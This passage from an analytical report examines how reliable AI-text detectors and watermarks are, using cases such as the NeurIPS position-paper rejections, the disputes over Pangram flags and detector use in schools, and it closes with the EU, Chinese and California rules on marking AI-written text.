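As well as shifting on average, writing style can become less varied. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) calculated how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text each month in Reddit stories, local news and computer-science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined in all three collections, although it had already been falling among the abstracts.

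The team also had three chatbots polish 2,000 older texts, and the variation fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model. By an automatic measure, the texts' meaning stayed nearly the same. This is good evidence that AI editing makes a collection of texts more uniform.

The link between AI use and the decline in the real collections is weaker. Sourati and colleagues estimated AI use with Binoculars, which flags predictable text, so the estimate might also rise if people's own writing became more uniform. In their statistical test, AI use predicted later declines on Reddit and among the abstracts, but not in local news. For Reddit, the test looked back 20 months, in data that ended only two years after ChatGPT's release. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, told Axios that even people who do not use chatbots start to write like them, which may be true, but the study did not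 follow such people.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found no significant loss of stylistic variety in monthly samples of new English web pages. Similarity of style had a correlation of 0.24 with the share of AI text. With fewer than three years of monthly data, that could easily be chance, but it is also compatible with a moderate loss of variety. Similarity of meaning did rise significantly.

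### Model text in later training data

Web pages become training data, so a chatbot's writing habits can pass to later models through pretraining. The best current estimate of AI text on the web comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

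This estimate relies on Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's detector, and on Binoculars for pages with English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to correct for false positives, and labelled collections to correct for AI text the detectors missed. Their statistical model allows the error rates to change over time, but they couldn't measure that change directly because they had no recent pages of known authorship.

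Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
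| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), on an analysis by the firm Graphite | New articles, since late 2024 | About 50% |

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprising because both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center counted only pages with "significant signs" of AI and did not correct for the detector's errors. Those differences probably explain part of the gap, but the uncertainty is larger than the first study's stated range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The 35% for recent pages is also uncertain, since they found a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages. All five figures come from style-based detectors.

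A model's training data may contain a higher or lower share of AI text than the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones, so a developer who favours well-known sites will collect less of it. A quality filter that selects for clear explanations, like the one used for Olmo 3, might keep more. For a model like K2-Horizon, whose pretraining corpus is nearly half synthetic, the web adds comparatively little AI text.

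Dolezal and colleagues warn of "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose variety. They note that researchers have not settled whether this happens when many different models produce the output. Yakura and colleagues add that new human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training, because chatbots now influence it too. Their results suggest that this influence on unaided speech is still modest.

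### Detectors calibrated on older writing

A small change in human writing can noticeably raise the false positive rate of a detector with a fixed cutoff. In the earlier example, a detector counted a feature found in 50% of human sentences, and its false positive rate on texts of 400 sentences was about 2%. If people start using the feature in 52% of their sentences, that rate rises to about 12%. Using longer texts does not solve this, because people use the feature more often in the extra sentences too. Commercial detectors combine many features, so a few newly popular words should affect them less. Yakura and colleagues studied only individual words, and it is unclear whether people are also adopting chatbots' sentence structures.

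The very low false positive rates in published tests may still hold for current writing, but checking them requires recent texts that people certainly wrote without AI. Researchers can't use a detector to select those texts, because it would discard the human writing that it misclassifies. Controlled studies can supply some. Abdulhai and colleagues, for instance, had 45 people write without a chatbot. Even if a detector flagged none of those essays, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 6%.

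## What happens when institutions act on detector scores

The chance that a flag is right depends partly on what share of the checked texts are AI-written, as the example of 1,000 essays in the first section showed. Teachers, publishers and conference chairs who have to act on a flag rarely know that share.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a university checks 10,000 texts with a detector that catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 10% of the texts are AI-written, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 AI-written texts and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags 95 AI-written texts and 99 human-written ones, so 49% of its flags are correct. The table also shows the results for a false positive rate of 0.01%.

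| Share of texts that are AI-written | False positive rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 950 | about 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 95 | about 1 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9.5 | about 1 | 90% |

A short formula gives the same results:

odds that a flag is right = (AI-written texts / human-written texts) × (detection rate / false positive rate)

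When 1% of texts are AI-written, the odds that a given text is AI-written are 1 to 99. If a detector flags 95% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones, a flag multiplies those odds by 95, which makes them roughly even. If the detector flags only 0.01% of human-written texts, a flag multiplies the odds by 9,500, to about 96 to 1.

The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* reports that Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, puts the detector's false positive rate at about one in 10,000. The largest recent test found no false positives in 9,687 human texts, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of three in 10,000.

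Rare mistakes also add up when a detector is used often. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, cites a calculation by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. If each student hands in 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years and a detector checks them all, a detector with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag 5% to 10% of students at least once. The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. If they fall mostly on a few students whose prose resembles a chatbot's, a smaller number of students would face repeated accusations.

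### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, the track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors also had to declare how they had used AI. The track's chairs explained in a blog post for NeurIPS (2026) how they enforced the rule with Pangram 3.3.2.

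The software splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its text in flagged windows. A paper can therefore score 100% even if a person wrote some of the text in every window.

On the first scan, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%, and 42.7% scored at least 90%. The chairs found this surprisingly high. For comparison, they chose 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, because those papers resemble position papers and appeared before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or higher. With a sample of 159, the true rate of human-written papers scoring that high could still be as much as 1.9%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 18 of the 969 submissions to the NeurIPS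 track if people had written them all, far fewer than it actually flagged.

FAccT papers from 2025 also rarely looked AI-written, with only 1% of 204 scoring 50% or more. A general change in academic style up to that year is therefore unlikely to explain the NeurIPS result. However, the FAccT papers had all passed peer review, unlike the NeurIPS submissions.

A few AI-written sentences can make Pangram flag a long window, so the chairs ran it again with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of the papers that fell below 90% probably mixed human and AI text, but shorter windows also provide less evidence per window, so the detector misses more AI text. The chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers, and all ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with 100-word windows. If the detector also caught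 70% of such papers among the real submissions, about 18% of submissions would be as thoroughly AI-written as the test papers, though ten papers give only a rough estimate.

The chairs then tested which kinds of AI use Pangram flags. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways, from proofreading it to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the passages after the permitted edits, but it flagged the clearly forbidden uses. It also didn't flag any passage in which GPT-5.5 had written 20% or less of the text.

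Zero flags in ten passages is compatible with a true flag rate of up to 26%. For a whole paper to wrongly score 90%, the detector would have to misjudge dozens of windows. That would be almost impossible if the mistakes were independent, but they aren't, because the windows share an author and perhaps a copy-editing program. The 159 whole papers are better evidence on this point, but they predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how a paper would score if its author had used a chatbot for permitted copy-editing on every page.

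The chairs combined the scores with other information to decide what to do. A desk rejection is a rejection without peer review.

| Outcome | Pangram score | Other condition | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection without ordinary appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection without ordinary appeal | At least 80% | An author had several solo-authored submissions, at least one of them above this score, or had another desk rejection | 79 |
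| Desk rejection without ordinary appeal | At least 50% | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Request for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

In total, the chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and asked for evidence on 123 (12.7%). The share of papers that scored at least 90% with smaller windows was also 12.7%, but that is a different group.

For scores between 80% and 90%, whether authors could appeal depended on their other submissions and their declarations. An author who used AI heavily and declared it could score 79% and go on to review, while one who truthfully declared no AI use would be rejected if the detector mistakenly gave a score of 50%. The chairs presumably saw a high score with no declared AI use as a sign of dishonesty, which is reasonable if the score is right but penalises a wrongly flagged author for telling the truth.

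The chairs said they were strict because AI-generated prose can depart from what the authors meant, and volunteer reviewers then have to check it. They accepted that an author could use AI responsibly by verifying every line and using it only to rephrase their own ideas, but acknowledged that such authors are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule. This is the main objection to their method, since the detector measures the style of the final text and the policy concerns how the authors produced it. The chairs replied that the research community should not have to bear the burden of making finer distinctions.

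The 123 groups of authors had until 15 June to supply an online version history. It had to show the paper before AI edits, just after the most substantial ones, and as submitted, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. Authors who wrote without AI would have no "pre-AI" and "post-AI" versions to identify, although the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence. The June newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) repeated the numbers but gave no appeal results, and the conference does not appear to have published any. The results would not show who wrote each paper, because an honest author who had kept no drafts could also fail.

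Another machine-learning conference, ICML, punished AI use in the same year without judging style. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use language models had used them in 795 reviews. The organisers did not use a generic AI-text detector, and a person checked every flagged review. The conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the agreement. ICML's rule was also easier to apply because it banned all use of language models, so nobody had to decide how much editing was allowed.

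### Disputes over published writing

News stories about accusations aren't enough to calculate a detector's error rate. If Pangram checked a million human texts and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, a hundred innocent writers could come forward and the company's figure would still be correct. The disputes of 2026 are more useful for showing which questions a score doesn't answer.

In March the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Ballard had first published it herself, and Hachette had released it in Britain the previous autumn. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had been complaining about the prose for months, but that Hachette acted shortly after *The New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use. Pangram had identified the text as AI-generated,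 and *The Atlantic* reports that this was part of the reason for the cancellation.

Ballard denied using AI herself. She said that an acquaintance she had hired had used AI tools on the book, and that her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do", according to Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use*. If her account is true, the detector correctly flagged the text, but many readers were wrong to think she had used AI. A detector score cannot show which of the people who worked on a manuscript used AI.

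In one unusually clear case, nobody disputed the detector's score, only whether it mattered. The billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US Treasury secretary in a guest column for *The Wall Street Journal* in August. The economist Claudia Sahm ran the column through Pangram and posted that all of it was classified as machine-written, according to Fast Company Middle East. Druckenmiller then confirmed that he had used AI and compared it to using a calculator. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports that the *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the column on the grounds that what matters is whether the argument is the author's own and whether the author has the standing to make it.

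Albergotti also scanned a month of guest columns in the *Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Of 310 pieces, Pangram labelled ten as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI. At the company's claimed false positive rate, 310 human-written columns would produce an average of 0.03 false flags, so all ten labels are probably correct. If the rate were 1%, about three of the ten could be mistakes.

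One of the ten, published in the *Post*, was by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, and scored 100%. Schnell said that the essay came from his own thinking, that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that the newspaper had then edited it several times. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like himself. He described much less AI use than most readers would infer from "100%". Because the score counts flagged windows, AI rewriting spread across the essay could produce 100% even if the argument and much of the wording were his, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether that happened.

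Repeated scans of the same text do not always give the same result. University of Maryland researchers, working with four Pangram employees, used the detector to study American newspapers and found AI text in more than 9% of 186,000 articles, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). Their database also labelled individual opinion pieces. James Taranto of *The Wall Street Journal* ran three of his newspaper's pieces through Pangram's website and asked the writers about them. Requarth quotes the results.

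| Writer | Label in the database | Taranto's scan | The writer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but does not paste its output into drafts |
| Spencer | AI | 44% AI, 56% human | Does not use AI |
| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in AI-edited text but has stopped |

All three verdicts changed. Pangram may have updated its software between the scans, or the two copies of an article may have differed slightly. Taranto concluded that such inconsistency discredits any accusation based on Pangram. The inconsistency is a good reason not to accuse a named person on the basis of one scan, but it doesn't undo the detector's low error rates over thousands of texts. Jenna Russell, the study's lead author, told Taranto that the researchers accuse no one and report only overall trends. Requarth objects that the database put labels next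 to writers' names, and that Spero has accused individual journalists on social media.

Requarth, who teaches at New York University, first argued that detectors are suitable only for studying large groups of texts. After consulting independent computer scientists, he withdrew that claim and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from the major models. He still expects it to make more mistakes in real use than the company reports.

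The most detailed account from an accused writer is Freddie deBoer's *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. A reader had accused him of using AI in a year-old essay about writers he admires. He denies it and says no language model has written or edited anything he publishes. When he checked, Pangram labelled the disputed section of about 300 words 100% AI-written, but labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, 100% human-written, both with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, he could get Pangram to label those human too.

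A founder of Pangram replied below the post that version 3.3 judges segments of roughly 150 to 350 words, and acknowledged that this causes confusion. Scanning the whole essay can place a section in a segment with different neighbouring text, which changes the evidence for that segment. With a fixed cutoff, even a small change in probability, such as from 0.76 to 0.74, can reverse the label. This could explain the contradiction, but it doesn't justify attaching "high confidence" to both results.

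The segments also explain why Pangram reported 100% AI text when deBoer added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017, although AI had written only 23% of the total. He could also get Pangram to label everything human by hiding AI text inside a long human passage. That weakens his best defence, because a clean scan of the whole essay doesn't clear the disputed 300 words, and the scans can't settle who wrote them. He also argues that it would be strange to have a chatbot write such an odd, unprofitable essay, but accepts that a guilty writer would have reasons to lie.

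DeBoer also spent about fifteen minutes writing a paragraph against free school lunches that Pangram labelled 100% AI-written. Pangram's founder compared this to carrying a gun-shaped object through an airport scanner, and said the company should consider such deliberate tricks separately from ordinary error rates. That is fair, since one contrived paragraph doesn't show how often mistakes happen. But deBoer also had a good reply, which was that some people may write that way without trying, and the detector can't distinguish them from an AI.

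He worries that critics will cut up essays until a detector flags a piece. A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 sections of 300 words. If each section had an independent 0.19% chance of a false flag, the higher of two rates that deBoer attributes to Pangram, the chance of at least one would be about 3%. Someone who checked 100 honest essays this way would expect to find about three with a flagged section. An accuser who posts only that section hides how many others passed.

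### Schools and universities

In a poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used an AI detector during the previous school year. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* describes the case of Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland. One of her teachers sent her a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI for an assignment about music. She denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher did not reply, and Ostovitz got a lower grade. The teacher later said they had never seen her message. After meeting Ostovitz's mother, the teacher no longer believed the student had used AI.

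Even if the program's figure was accurate, it meant that Ostovitz had probably written the assignment herself. Edward Tian, the chief executive of GPTZero, told NPR that a GPTZero score below 50% means the text was more likely written by a person. Percentages from different detectors can also mean different things. GPTZero's is the likelihood that AI wrote the work, whereas Turnitin's is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote. Turnitin considers its scores of 20% or lower less reliable.

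Turnitin warns on its website that its AI detection "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Broward County in Florida, which pays Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years, told NPR that the tool is for conversation and feedback rather than grading, and that teachers have the final say. Ostovitz's district does not pay for detection software and advises teachers not to rely on it, but her teacher used a detector anyway.

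John Grady, who teaches near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, he checks how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made, and talks to the student if both look suspicious. He estimates that about 75% of those who used AI admit it, and he lets them rewrite the essay for less credit. An innocent student might also confess, accepting a small penalty to end the matter, so the admissions are imperfect evidence. Still, this follow-up can be much more reliable than a score alone. Suppose half of flagged students used AI, and that 80% of AI users but only 5% of other students leave a suspiciously short editing record. Such a record multiplies the odds by 16, raising the chance that a flagged student used AI from 50% to 94%.

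A second detector, which Ostovitz requested, would add less because it examines the same text. If both programs treat formal or repetitive prose as a sign of AI, they may make the same mistake. Zi Shi, who attends Grady's school and whose first language is Mandarin, told NPR that his limited vocabulary makes his writing repetitive. GPTZero flagged one of his assignments, and his teacher suggested that the writing program Grammarly might be responsible. Shi said he used it only to clean up his own work. Carrie Cofer, an English teacher in Cleveland, got a score of about 90% from GPTZero for a chapter of her doctoral dissertation.

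Teachers can check a detector on work that their own students wrote before ChatGPT's release. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle ran Pangram on 278 such reading responses from a university course, and it labelled all of them human. The true false positive rate for these kinds of responses could still be about 1%, but this test is more relevant to the course than a company's average over other kinds of writing. It doesn't show whether current students write differently.

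Many universities have decided against using AI detectors. New York University has switched off Turnitin's AI detection, according to Requarth, and the University of Texas at Austin has banned third-party detectors for evaluating student work. He lists Berkeley, Yale and MIT among those that reached similar conclusions. The University of Kentucky notes in its guidance that a detector's accuracy can change in much less than a semester as companies release new models. The same detector could therefore differ in accuracy between two essays from the same course.

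Detectors also miss students who try to evade them. A New York teacher told The Atlantic that some papers Pangram labelled entirely human did not seem to be the students' own work. The magazine's reporter ran short articles by ChatGPT and Claude through a program called Walter Writes AI, and Pangram labelled every result human. A school that punishes only flagged students will therefore mostly catch those who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

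### Who has to prove what

The NeurIPS chairs openly placed the burden of proof on authors and said they expect records of AI use to become a normal requirement. Their argument is strongest for a conference with published rules, a high share of suspicious papers, and authors who agreed to declare how they worked. Even there, some scientists want to separate a reviewer's choice from a punishment. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, reviewers pledge not to review papers whose prose seems predominantly AI-generated. They say they are deciding how to spend their own unpaid time, and are not suggesting that venues reject papers on evidence of AI text alone.

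A student has more to lose and may never have been told to keep drafts. The ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports advice that accused students immediately ask for the evidence and method behind the accusation. Students at public universities may also have a constitutional right to due process. But a student can examine little of what produced a commercial detector's score, because the company does not publish the detector's training examples or the calculation behind a particular verdict.

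In July, the newsletter platform Substack added a Pangram scan that readers can run on posts. Substack co-founder Chris Best argued that doubt about authorship damages trust in all writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully. One critic quoted by CJR called the feature "guilty until proven human". 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* reports similar complaints. Spero told CJR that people distrust Pangram because so many earlier detectors were bad.

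In its 2024 technical report, Pangram strongly discouraged using its classifier as the sole judge of academic integrity and said that users should combine it with other evidence. Accused writers often have to find that evidence themselves. DeBoer paid for a Pangram licence to investigate the accusation against him, and pointed out that a young writer might not have the money or reputation to respond as he did. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors before handing it in. She rewrites any of her own sentences that they mark as possibly AI-generated, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

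## Evidence of origin that does not depend on style

A style-based detector infers where a text came from using patterns that can also appear in human writing and that models can stop producing. Developers can provide better evidence by watermarking the text as the model generates it, keeping a copy of the output, or digitally signing the file. Writers can provide evidence of their own work by keeping a record of their drafts.

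### How a watermark works

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known scheme. Before each token is chosen, the software seeds a random number generator with a secret key and the preceding text. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red one by e^δ.

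In the invented corpus, "suggest" follows "The results" 30% of the time. If "suggest" is green at that point, "show" and "underscore" are red, and δ is 1, the probability of "suggest" rises to about 54%. After a different word, the lists change and "suggest" may be red, so it does not become more common throughout the text. Some later schemes use one fixed green list, according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). A fixed list makes the same words more common throughout, which amounts to a faint style, but only someone with the key knows which words they are.

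To check a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If g of the T tokens are green, the score is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count. *BiMark* (2025) explains that the lists are random, so the green share of an unmarked text should be close to γ. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 140 green tokens, z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. About one unmarked text in 130 million would have a count that high by chance. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) still uses this score.

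The 2023 paper considers a cutoff of z = 4, which gives a false positive rate of 0.003%, or about one text in 33,000. That figure assumes that token colours are independent. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that z-scores are imprecise and produce more false positives than expected. Repetition is one likely reason. If a writer uses the same phrase ten times, its tokens have the same colours each time, so the detector counts a single coincidence ten times.

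A watermark detector's false positive rate should be about the same for someone writing in a second language as for a novelist, since neither knows the watermark's token lists. A watermark also avoids the theoretical limit on detecting unmarked text, because a developer could mark the output of a model that otherwise imitated human writing perfectly.

### Short, edited and predictable text

The table shows what happens to the example when the text is shorter or someone changes it. It assumes that each list depends only on the previous token.

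| Text | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens counted | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 200 | 100 | 140 | 5.7 |
| A quarter of the answer | 50 | 25 | 35 | 2.8 |
| A person rewrites the second half | 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 |
| A person replaces half the tokens, scattered at random | 200 | 100 | 110 | 1.4 |

Scattered edits do more damage because replacing a token also changes the list for the next token. Translation replaces every token, so it would normally remove this kind of mark.

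The mark also needs a real choice between words. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99%, a δ of 1 lowers that only to about 97%. Quotations and standard legal wording therefore need many more tokens before the mark can be detected. The 2023 paper also describes a strict version that forbids red tokens entirely. Detection then takes only 16 tokens, whatever the text, but the ban would sometimes rule out the only correct word.

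Perplexity detectors wrongly flag the US Constitution as AI-written, whereas a watermark detector would probably miss a copy that a chatbot recited.

### SynthID-Text

Google built a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024. The company believed this was the first large-scale use of a watermark for generated text, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

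SynthID-Text chooses tokens through a kind of tournament. In a simple version, the software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities, then chooses between them using a secret score based on the key and the preceding text. In the invented corpus, "show" has a probability of 60%, so both candidates are "show" 36% of the time and exactly one is "show" 48% of the time. If the score favours "show" in half of those mixed cases, the overall probability of "show" is 36% + 24%, which is still 60%. Any one key favours particular tokens at particular points, and the detector checks for that pattern. Averaged over all possible keys, though, the model's probabilities stay the same.

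Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?* describes two modes of watermarking. One makes the watermark stronger but slightly lowers the quality of the text, and the other preserves the quality. Google tested the second on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and compared how often users gave them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings showed no significant loss of quality. This is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark in ordinary chats, but such ratings are too crude to detect small losses, such as a slightly worse word in a poem.

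Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID, its own watermarking tool, "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content. Most of the reasons have little to do with the mathematics of the watermark.

### What a mark can and cannot show

A strong watermark score shows that software using a particular key chose many of the words. It doesn't identify the user or show whether the ideas were the user's own. A person who quotes a long chatbot answer in an article also copies the watermark.

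A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text, because only cooperating developers mark their text. SynthID-Text adds its mark when software picks each token and leaves the model itself unchanged, so someone who downloads an Olmo model and runs it at home can use software without a watermark. Suppose that half of all AI-written texts carry a mark and that detectors find 90% of those marks. Then 55% of AI-written texts would appear unmarked. If half of the texts a teacher receives are AI-written, there is still about a 35% chance that AI wrote one that appears unmarked.

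Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company marks its text at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test that needs no key. The tester puts the same few words after many different openings and records which token the model tends to choose next. If a watermark sets its lists from those few words, it should shift the choice the same way after every opening. The test misses the watermark if one next token is already almost certain or if the watermark is inactive at that point. A model may also have an ordinary bias toward certain tokens that looks exactly like a watermark.

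### Records kept by the provider

A company that runs a chatbot could store its answers and search them for a disputed text. This would not require changing how the chatbot words its answers, and a long, distinctive match would be strong evidence that the company's system produced the words. Short matches prove little, since many people write phrases like "Thank you for your email" themselves.

Companies can store fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a text, instead of the answers themselves. But an ordinary fingerprint of a whole answer changes if someone moves a comma. A useful system has to compare many overlapping passages, or use fingerprints that tolerate small changes, which makes accidental matches more likely.

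Searching a chatbot's stored answers can also make a student's own work look like cheating. If a student writes an essay and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, the answer is almost entirely the student's work, but the search would still find a match. Only the student's request, which contains the original draft, would show what happened.

A company that stores users' requests as well as its chatbot's answers also stores their medical worries and unpublished work. If everyone could search these records, someone who guessed the wording of a private letter could check whether a chatbot had written it. There is no central record for models that people run on their own computers.

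### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as the name of the program that made it. To make tampering detectable, a provider calculates a fingerprint of the content and its metadata and signs that fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nothing in the signed file has changed. The main standard for this is C2PA, which many camera and software companies support.

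Signed metadata works much better for images than for prose. People usually share a photograph as a file, but they copy sentences out of a chat window and paste them into an email or a form, which leaves the metadata behind. A provider could offer every answer as a signed document, but a user who wanted to hide an answer's origin would only have to copy the text.

A valid digital signature shows who vouches for a file and that the file hasn't changed since they signed it. A newspaper could sign its articles so that readers can tell them from forgeries. But an author can also sign an answer pasted from a chatbot, so a person's signature doesn't show how they produced the text.

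### Records of the writing process

Many word processors keep a version history that records when each change was made. The history of an essay written over three evenings, with false starts and moved paragraphs, looks quite different from that of an essay pasted in all at once. The NeurIPS chairs demanded this kind of evidence from some authors. It can also show how a text written partly by a person and partly by a model was put together, which no watermark can do.

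A cheat can fake a document's writing history by retyping a chatbot's answer slowly or using a program that imitates typing. A full history with changes of mind is harder to fake than a finished text, but it can be done. An innocent writer can also leave a suspicious history by writing by hand first, dictating, or drafting in one program and pasting into another.

Treating missing drafts as proof that a student used a chatbot would be a serious mistake. Suppose that 10 of 100 students had a chatbot write their essays, and that 6 of them have no usable drafts. If 18 of the 90 honest students have none either, then three-quarters of the students without drafts wrote their own essays. A school can reduce this problem by telling students in advance what to keep and giving them a program that saves it, but that doesn't help with essays already written.

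Honest writers also give up some privacy when they share a version history, which can contain deleted insults, a colleague's comments, the name of a confidential source, and the times when someone was working. Software that logs every keystroke collects even more. In many disputes, it would be enough for the writer to show the history to one trusted person instead of handing over a copy.

### Legal duties to mark AI-written text

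The European Union has the broadest duty of the three jurisdictions to make AI-written text detectable. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market before then until 2 December 2026 to comply. That extension has expired, so the duty now covers older systems too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

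A provider can choose among watermarks, metadata, logging, fingerprints and other methods, as long as the overall solution is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other solutions as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission says a mark without a means of detecting it is not enough. It exempts single words, captions, source code, grammar correction, minor polishing and AI translations of text. Summaries and rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning need a mark. A good deal of text written or altered by AI can therefore legally go unmarked.

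The final version of a voluntary code of practice requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens and makes logging and fingerprinting optional, according to the law firm Freshfields. Mondaq reports that an earlier draft suggested logging or fingerprinting where other marks are unreliable, as with text. The code also requires signed and time-stamped metadata, and the news-technology body IPTC says that only C2PA meets that description. Another law firm, PLMJ, notes that the code itself classes watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods. That is fair, since the table above shows how easily editing can hide the mark in a 200-token text.

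The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it, but the legal duty does not depend on signing.

Readers may not see any of these marks. The Act requires a visible disclosure on AI-generated text only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission explains that even this text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper column written largely by a chatbot could qualify for that exception.

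China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which have applied since 1 September 2025, require some services to put a visible notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of a text, or to display one beside it. Providers must also add hidden labels to the metadata of generated files. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. A user can ask for a version without the visible notice, but must then take responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

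Chinese platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find no label and the user hasn't declared the file AI-generated, they must mark it as suspected AI content when they detect other traces of generation. Pasted text loses its metadata, and the other traces could include its style, so people could again be falsely accused because of how they write.

California's AI Transparency Act does not require AI-generated text to be marked. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that write, but its requirements cover only images, video and audio, as TechInformed notes. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed the start from January to August 2026, and the first requirements took effect on 2 August, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). A further amendment, Senate Bill 1000, became law on 30 September and took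 effect immediately. It removes the threshold of one million monthly users, so smaller providers now have the same duties (bill published by CalMatters, 2026). It also drops the requirement to offer users a visible label and leaves text out of the marking rules.

### Origin and reliability

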